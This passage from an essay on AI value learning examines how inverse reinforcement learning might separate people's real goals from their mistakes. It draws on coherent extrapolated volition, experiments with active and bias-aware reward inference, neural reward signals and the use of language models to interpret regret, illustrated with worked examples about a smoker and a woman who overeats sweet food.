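The best-known version in AI alignment is coherent extrapolated volition, which Dearnaley thought too vague. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows where it is helps Fred by giving him box B, which he would have asked for if he had known. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI system should do this for humanity as a whole. It would predict what people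 would want if they knew more and "were more the people we wished we were", and act where the predictions agree. Yudkowsky soon considered the document out of date.

Fred's case is easy because he has one clear goal and lacks one fact. The proud man's case is harder. More knowledge would remove his false beliefs about foreigners, and his hostility may depend on those beliefs. But he might learn everything about his neighbours and still dislike them. The test then implies that hostility is one of his values, which may be an accurate description of him. It doesn't follow that an assistant should help him act on it. Dale and Saad note that some people are sadists, and that working out what people prefer doesn't settle whether an AI system should promote it. Yudkowsky's requirement that people's extrapolated wishes agree would filter out some of these wants, but not a prejudice that nearly everyone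 shared.

### Is reflection open to the same doubts?

People's ability to reflect also evolved, and some psychologists think reasoning evolved largely for persuading others. Street argues against realists who hope that reflection can correct for evolution's influence on values. She says that people reflect on a value by judging it against their other values, which selection also shaped, so reflection can't be relied on to remove that influence.

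This is a serious problem if we want to discover values that hold independently of us, because comparing our values with each other would never reveal an error that they all shared. It is much less serious if we want to find out what the neighbour values. When he judges his suspicion by his sense of fairness, he uses a standard that evolution helped to shape, but it is still his standard. If he replaced it with one unconnected to his history, the result would no longer describe him.

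He can still reflect badly, by rationalizing, forgetting awkward facts or agreeing with whoever spoke last. These failings are a good reason to distrust particular conclusions. He can often discover them by his own standards, whether or not reasoning evolved for winning arguments. For instance, he might notice that he changes his mind every time he visits his brother.

A different worry is that endorsement never ends. If a want counts only when the person endorses it, perhaps the endorsement counts only when she endorses that, and so on for ever. But a learner doesn't need to climb an infinite ladder. Write *A* for all of someone's attitudes, including her attitudes about how to reflect, and *F*(*A*) for the attitudes she would have after another round of reflection. If

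*F*(*A*) = *A*,

further rounds change nothing, and she can stop. Yudkowsky allowed extrapolation to apply to itself in this way. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky wrote that extrapolated humankind "may choose to change its dynamic", meaning the very procedure that was working out its wishes.

So the regress is harmless if reflection settles, but it could settle in more than one place. Suppose the proud man trusts his elders, who tell him to keep away from foreigners and to go on trusting his elders. Each time he reflects, he consults them and keeps the same views. Now suppose he first spends a year working alongside the family next door, likes them, and decides that his own experience is a better guide than his elders. From then on, he consults his experience when he reflects, and keeps his new views. Both sets of attitudes satisfy the equation, and he would sincerely endorse whichever he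 reached. A learner that predicted his reflection starting with a visit to his elders would conclude that he values keeping foreigners out, while one that started with the year of work would conclude that he doesn't.

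## Evidence that could separate goals from errors

Besides watching a person's everyday choices, a learner can change her surroundings, study people whose goals it already knows, watch her get used to something new, examine her brain, or ask her what she regrets. Any of these might settle a question that would stay open however many everyday choices the learner observed, but only if the learner also assumes something about how people work.

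### Changing the surroundings

If someone still wants something when it no longer has its usual consequence, they probably didn't want it only for that consequence. Couples who use contraception still want sex, so children can't be their only reason for wanting it. Conversely, a man who gives up his morning run when his running partner moves away was probably running for the company.

Persistence can be misleading evidence of a goal, though, because habits and confusion also persist. The Lausanne players gave nearly as much when the other players were all computers. They may have enjoyed cooperating for its own sake or misunderstood the rules, and this comparison couldn't show which.

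*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a learner that chooses environments from a list, one at a time, and asks an expert to demonstrate in each. It first goes through the list in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward function, then picks whichever environment should reveal most about the parts it is still unsure of. In one test, a simulated walker moved through mazes containing three goals of different value, and the learner had 100 mazes to choose from. A version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100.

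The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. The walker then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach. However, some parts of a reward function affect behaviour only in environments that aren't on the list, so more demonstrations will never reveal them. For instance, someone who has always needed her salary gives little sign of whether she would work without it.

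The method also assumes that the walker plans optimally, apart from a known amount of noise. Without an assumption like this, no set of mazes could resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because a second walker who hates the goals and always plans as badly as the first one plans well would behave identically in every maze.

### Learning how people make mistakes

A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues point out that an algorithm inferring her preferences can't tell, if it allows only for random error, whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. An algorithm that assumes the wrong bias may do worse. If it treats her as a hyperbolic discounter,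 it might infer that she enjoys writing through the night and delete her draft to let her repeat the experience.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of choosing a bias in advance. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which they admit is a strong assumption because people have different habits for different tasks. This alone doesn't exclude the walker who hates the goals, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

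They tested the idea on twelve simulated walkers in small grids. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. When some rewards were known, the program first trained a neural network to predict a walker's policy from a grid and its rewards, using 7,000 grids. It then kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards for another 1,000 grids until the predicted behaviour matched the walker's. When no rewards were known, it started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

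The table shows the share of the possible reward an optimal planner would collect for the walker if it used the inferred rewards. The last column shows how often the program predicted the moves of a walker who doesn't foresee temptation, in grids with new walls.

| How the learner got its planner | Reward collected, average over all walkers | Moves predicted correctly, tempted walker |
|---|---|---|
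| Assumed an optimal walker | 67.0% | 60.1% |
| Assumed a Boltzmann-rational walker | 79.7% | 59.4% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 58.6% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 61.8% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting from nothing | 2.6% | 71.1% |

The program in the last row predicted behaviour best but learned almost nothing about what the walkers wanted. Its reward score was 2.6% for all twelve, which suggests that it attributed all their behaviour to the planner, as in the degenerate explanation where the smoker wants nothing and her behaviour serves no goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had this danger in mind when they asked how anyone could learn biases accurately without limiting the kinds of error people can make.

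Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner helped, but that a neural network's imprecision hurt performance more than the learning improved it. When the walker planned perfectly, an exact planner collected 98.1% and the learned ones about 87%. Their detailed results favor learning more than their conclusion suggests. The exact planner averaged only 71.9% over all twelve walkers, because it collected less than 9% for two of the noisy ones. They recommended a middle course, combining data with known facts about human bias. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) takes one such approach, using a planner with limited attention.

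In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner, using examples with known rewards. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrations were only gestures towards the goal. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer, a robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that copied the gestures scored 0 or less. The network could even learn from an arm that reached towards the wrong place, provided it was always wrong in the same way. The method also came close to a perfect score on Shah's grids.

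These results relied on data from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. In a harder version of the pick-up task, where the arm circled a wrong position, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.02 when the researchers cut the data to 80 tasks with 100 labelled situations each.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, given enough data and a suitable network, the method approaches the best possible guess, which is the average reward among people who behave in the same way:

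*R*<sub>inferred</sub> = E[*R* | behaviour].

Suppose three-quarters of the smokers in the training data value a cigarette at 2.2 and a quarter at −5, and that they all buy one on 90% of mornings. The method would infer a value of 0.75 × 2.2 − 0.25 × 5 = 0.4 for each of them. An assistant that used this figure would order cigarettes for everyone, including the quarter who would be worse off.

In these experiments, the known rewards came from simulators whose programmers had written both the goals and the mistakes. Schwarzer and colleagues say that extending the method to rewards that someone has to estimate, for example from facial expressions, is an open problem. For a real smoker, somebody has to decide whether to label a cigarette 2.2 or −5, and in doing so answers the question the learner was supposed to answer.

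One way to get known rewards from real people is to give them a goal and see how well they pursue it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, used such exercises to estimate each person's rationality level, β, for each kind of feedback. They found that the estimates improved reward inference even when people had systematic biases, and that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. With β = 1, a smoker for whom a cigarette is really worth −5 has a 0.7% chance of buying one on any morning, so a learner that assumes β = 1 treats a single purchase as strong evidence against the true value. With β = 0.1, the chance is 38%, and the same purchase is only weak evidence. A learner that assumes a low β takes longer to reach the wrong conclusion, but it will still reach it if she keeps buying cigarettes.

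An assigned goal also has to produce the same mistakes as the person's own goals. A smoker who steers a dot towards coloured squares for an experimenter may be careless in much the same way as she is elsewhere, but the task can't measure how cravings affect her planning because she doesn't crave coloured squares.

Researchers can also set preferences for a language model and check which preferences a learner recovers. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), the method that estimated preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than versions that held preferences fixed at the intended ones. The preferences it estimated differed from those the language models were meant to have. The language models may really have been acting on the estimated preferences, or the method may have misclassified some of their errors as preferences.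 Better prediction is some evidence for the first explanation, but Shah's grids show how weak such evidence can be.

### Watching someone learn

Most IRL methods treat a person's behaviour as settled. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) starts with an example in which you watch a friend try out slot machines in a casino. You can see which machines he plays but not what he wins, and you want to know how good he thinks each one is.

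They assume that he picks machine *a* with probability

*q*<sub>*a*</sub> = *v*((μ<sub>*a*</sub> − κ) / σ<sub>*a*</sub>),

where μ<sub>*a*</sub> is his estimate of its average payout and σ<sub>*a*</sub> is his uncertainty about that estimate. The function *v* rises from 0 to 1, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two machines, A and B, an observer can reverse the formula to find how much better he thinks A is:

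μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub> = σ<sub>A</sub>*v*⁻¹(*q*<sub>A</sub>) − σ<sub>B</sub>*v*⁻¹(*q*<sub>B</sub>).

Suppose the player chooses machine A 69% of the time, and *v* is the cumulative normal distribution. If his uncertainty about each machine is 1, he thinks A pays about 1 unit more than B. If he has played both enough to reduce that uncertainty to 0.2, the same 69% means he thinks A pays only about 0.2 units more. A Boltzmann learner with a fixed β would infer the same preference in both cases. The observer can calculate the player's uncertainty from how often he has played each machine, given his initial uncertainty and how much the payouts vary.

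This separates what people want from what they have had time to learn. For example, a man who orders an unfamiliar dish on his first evening abroad may only be curious, and a learner that ignored his curiosity would overestimate how much he likes the dish.

The method works only while he is still exploring. If he chooses A 69% of the time and the observer mistakes this for 70%, the estimated gap between the machines (with an uncertainty of 1) changes from 0.99 to 1.05. When he has nearly settled on A, mistaking 99% for 99.9% changes the estimate from 4.7 to 6.2. A woman who has smoked for ten years settled long ago, so the useful evidence was in her first few weeks of smoking, which probably nobody recorded.

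Petriconi and colleagues try to recover the learner's beliefs rather than the true payouts, which are hard to infer for machines he soon abandons. They also assume that he learns by something close to a known family of rules, and well enough that his average loss, compared with always playing the best machine, becomes negligible. They tested the method on simulated learners with four options. Even if the assumptions held for a real gambler, the method would show which slot machine he thinks is best, but not whether he wants to be in the casino.

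### Reward signals in the brain

Two people can behave identically for opposite reasons, and examining their reasoning may make it possible to tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if he had a better one, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win big, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading her code could see whether she used the cards or Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose.

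Examining the brain directly avoids the theorem, which covers only what people do. But variables in a brain aren't labeled, so researchers need some other way to know that the one they call "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies this approach to 3,194 moves that a language model made in a grid where the best moves are known exactly. The researchers trained probes, small programs that read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, and used them to test whether bad moves came from false beliefs, unsuitable preferences or a failure to act on either. A value learner would want to know the same about the smoker, but a brain is much harder to inspect. AI researchers can examine every connection in an artificial network and replay its activity without noise, while neuroscientists had, by 2024, recorded at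 most about a million neurons at once in a mouse.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap, suggests several ways to find the brain's reward function. One uses dopamine neurons, which fire more when things go better than expected and less when they go worse. In the standard model, their signal is

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now),

where *r* is the reward, *V* is how much reward the brain expects from each situation onwards, and γ is the discount rate. Someone who measured δ and knew *V* could solve for *r*. Suppose a woman expects 3 units of reward from a coffee break, eats a biscuit, and then expects 1 more unit from the rest of the break. If δ is 0.5 and we ignore discounting, the biscuit gave her 0.5 + 3 − 1 = 2.5. But if she had expected only 1 unit to begin with, the same signal would mean a reward of 0.5. The learner has to get her expectations right before it can use the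 signal.

The roadmap lists other difficulties. Reward has many components, including food, sleep, affection and recognition, and they change over a lifetime. Some also depend on the state of the body. Water stops being rewarding once we have drunk enough, but food never quite does, because we can store the surplus as fat. Different objectives can also fit brain recordings equally well. In one study, people who spoke only English listened to podcasts. A network trained to translate German into English predicted their brain activity as well as one trained to predict the next word, even though their brains were very unlikely to be translating German.

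The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which he estimates is roughly 96% of it, and a steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome largely fixes the steering subsystem, which sends rewards to the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks an adult's learned goals are too complicated to decode directly, so he would work out the innate drives behind them, especially the social ones, then edit those drives and build them into AI systems.

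Such research could help a value learner recognize by-products and mismatched appetites by showing which wants have their own reward signal, but it wouldn't show which signals to serve. Byrnes would edit the drives before using them, and the roadmap would discard those behind aggression and the pursuit of power, so both rely on a standard from outside this research. The roadmap also says that an AI system's values shouldn't simply copy human reward functions.

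Research on songbirds suggests that a reward signal can be closer to a value in some cases than in others. A young bird memorizes its tutor's song, and when it practises, its dopamine neurons fire more if it sings a phrase better than expected. The reward therefore depends on a standard the bird learned from another bird. The roadmap suggests that people may acquire artistic or cultural standards in a similar way. A signal like this might be fairly good evidence of what a pianist is trying to do. But Berridge's work implies that dopamine tracks "wanting" more than pleasure, so in the case of a drug user, a learner that recovered *r* perfectly might still be measuring how strongly the drug attracts the user.

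### Asking people, or a language model

Hardly anyone would conclude that the student who missed her deadline likes losing sleep. A learner could get the normative assumptions behind such judgements by asking people.

A single answer can do what years of watching can't. The learner in the earlier example gave odds of three to one that the smoker values smoking, and 1,000 mornings of purchases left those odds unchanged. Suppose she now says that yesterday's cigarette was a mistake. If 80% of weak-willed smokers would say this, but only 20% of those who value smoking, the odds become

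3 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.75,

so the learner now gives weak will a probability of 57%. The 80% and the 20% are assumptions about what such remarks mean. If both kinds of smoker were equally likely to say it, perhaps because they knew their doctor would disapprove, the odds would stay at three to one.

People are also unreliable judges of themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change what people say about their values, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. Psychologists discovered many biases only recently, so people relying on ordinary judgement must have missed them for centuries.

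Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, a learner should ask both whether a choice was a mistake and why. When someone calls a purchase a mistake, "I forgot I had some at home" suggests a memory lapse and "I couldn't stop thinking about it" suggests craving. "I was rude to leave the party for it" reveals a value that the purchases alone would not.

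Nobody can answer such questions about every choice, so a learner might consult a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text in which people explain, excuse and regret what they did. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) tests a related skill. Language models had to infer which food someone preferred from her walk towards restaurants that might be open or closed, and the paper compares their answers with the best possible inference from Bayes' rule. In the method it proposes, the language model suggests possible preferences and estimates what someone with each would do, and ordinary arithmetic then combines the estimates. This should help when someone acts on a false belief, like the walker who didn't know the noodle shop was closed. But the walkers in the test acted sensibly on what they knew, so the test didn't measure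 how well the models recognize a craving or a failure of will.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) summarizes research on whether language models understand other minds. The models did well on standard false-belief tests, but they often did worse when the questions were changed slightly, and they scored below people on broader tests. Most of that research dates from 2022 to 2024 and used models much weaker than today's, so it is poor evidence of what current models can do.

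It is harder to tell whether the models' judgements go wrong in the same places as ours. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), models judged whether people had behaved well towards others, and their verdicts shifted by up to almost 10% when the researchers changed the gender or region that a name suggested. A learner that relied on such verdicts might treat the same refusal to help as an error in one person and a considered choice in another. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) cites work by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which language models showed stronger cognitive biases than people do in moral decisions. If a model and a person share a bias, the learner may take their agreement as confirmation of the biased judgement.

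Other differences affect how a learner should use a model. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* studies the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and its title states the finding. This training may make a model's opinions about mistakes more sensible, but those opinions would then partly be the ones its developer preferred. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals in a learning task. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved alike. This is a good reason not to let a model choose in a person's place, but it is weaker evidence against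 asking a model to comment on choices the person has already made, which is a different task.

### Overeating sweet food

The woman who picks sweet food over plainer food 90% of the time gave the learner one equation with two unknowns, in which her weight on sweetness minus her weight on nourishment is 2.2. An assistant could change her surroundings by offering a sweet food that is as nourishing as the plainer one. If she picked it 96% of the time, her odds would be 24 to 1, so her weight on sweetness would be ln 24, or about 3.2, and her weight on nourishment would be about 1. The learner would no longer infer that she wants to be badly nourished, but it would still assume that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and that she knows how nourishing each food is.

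The assistant can check what she knows by giving her a goal, such as shopping for a friend who has to avoid sugar. If she buys hardly any biscuits, she can tell which foods to avoid, and ignorance doesn't explain what she eats at home. To learn how her planner handles temptation, the assistant would need data on similar people whose real liking for sweet food is already known.

Watching her learn would help with foods that are new to her. If she bought an unfamiliar sweet for two weeks and then gave it up because it made her feel ill, her early purchases would have reflected a mistaken expectation. This wouldn't work for the biscuits she has eaten for thirty years, because her expectations about those stopped changing long ago.

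Some of the remaining 3.2 units may be pleasure, and some may be the pull of seeing the packet. If 2 units are pull, she gains 1.2 units of pleasure and loses 1 unit of nourishment, so eating the biscuit leaves her 0.2 better off. If 2.5 units are pull, it leaves her 0.3 worse off. Brain recordings could in principle show which split is closer to the truth, but nobody can yet measure it that precisely in one person.

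Her own regrets may help show which snacks were mistakes. She might regret the biscuits she eats at her desk without noticing, but not the cake at her sister's birthday, though both contain the same amount of sugar. A language model could probably predict both answers, and make similar predictions about hundreds of snacks that nobody would bother to ask her about. But it might also have learned the disapproval of sweet food common in writing about diets, and count the cake as a mistake when she doesn't.

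The learner may now have evidence that she likes sweet food, understands its effects on her, and regrets eating some of it. That evidence doesn't establish how much she would give up now for better health in twenty years, and she may not have a settled answer. If she tells the assistant on Sunday to stop ordering biscuits and on Wednesday to start again, the evidence doesn't determine which request to follow.
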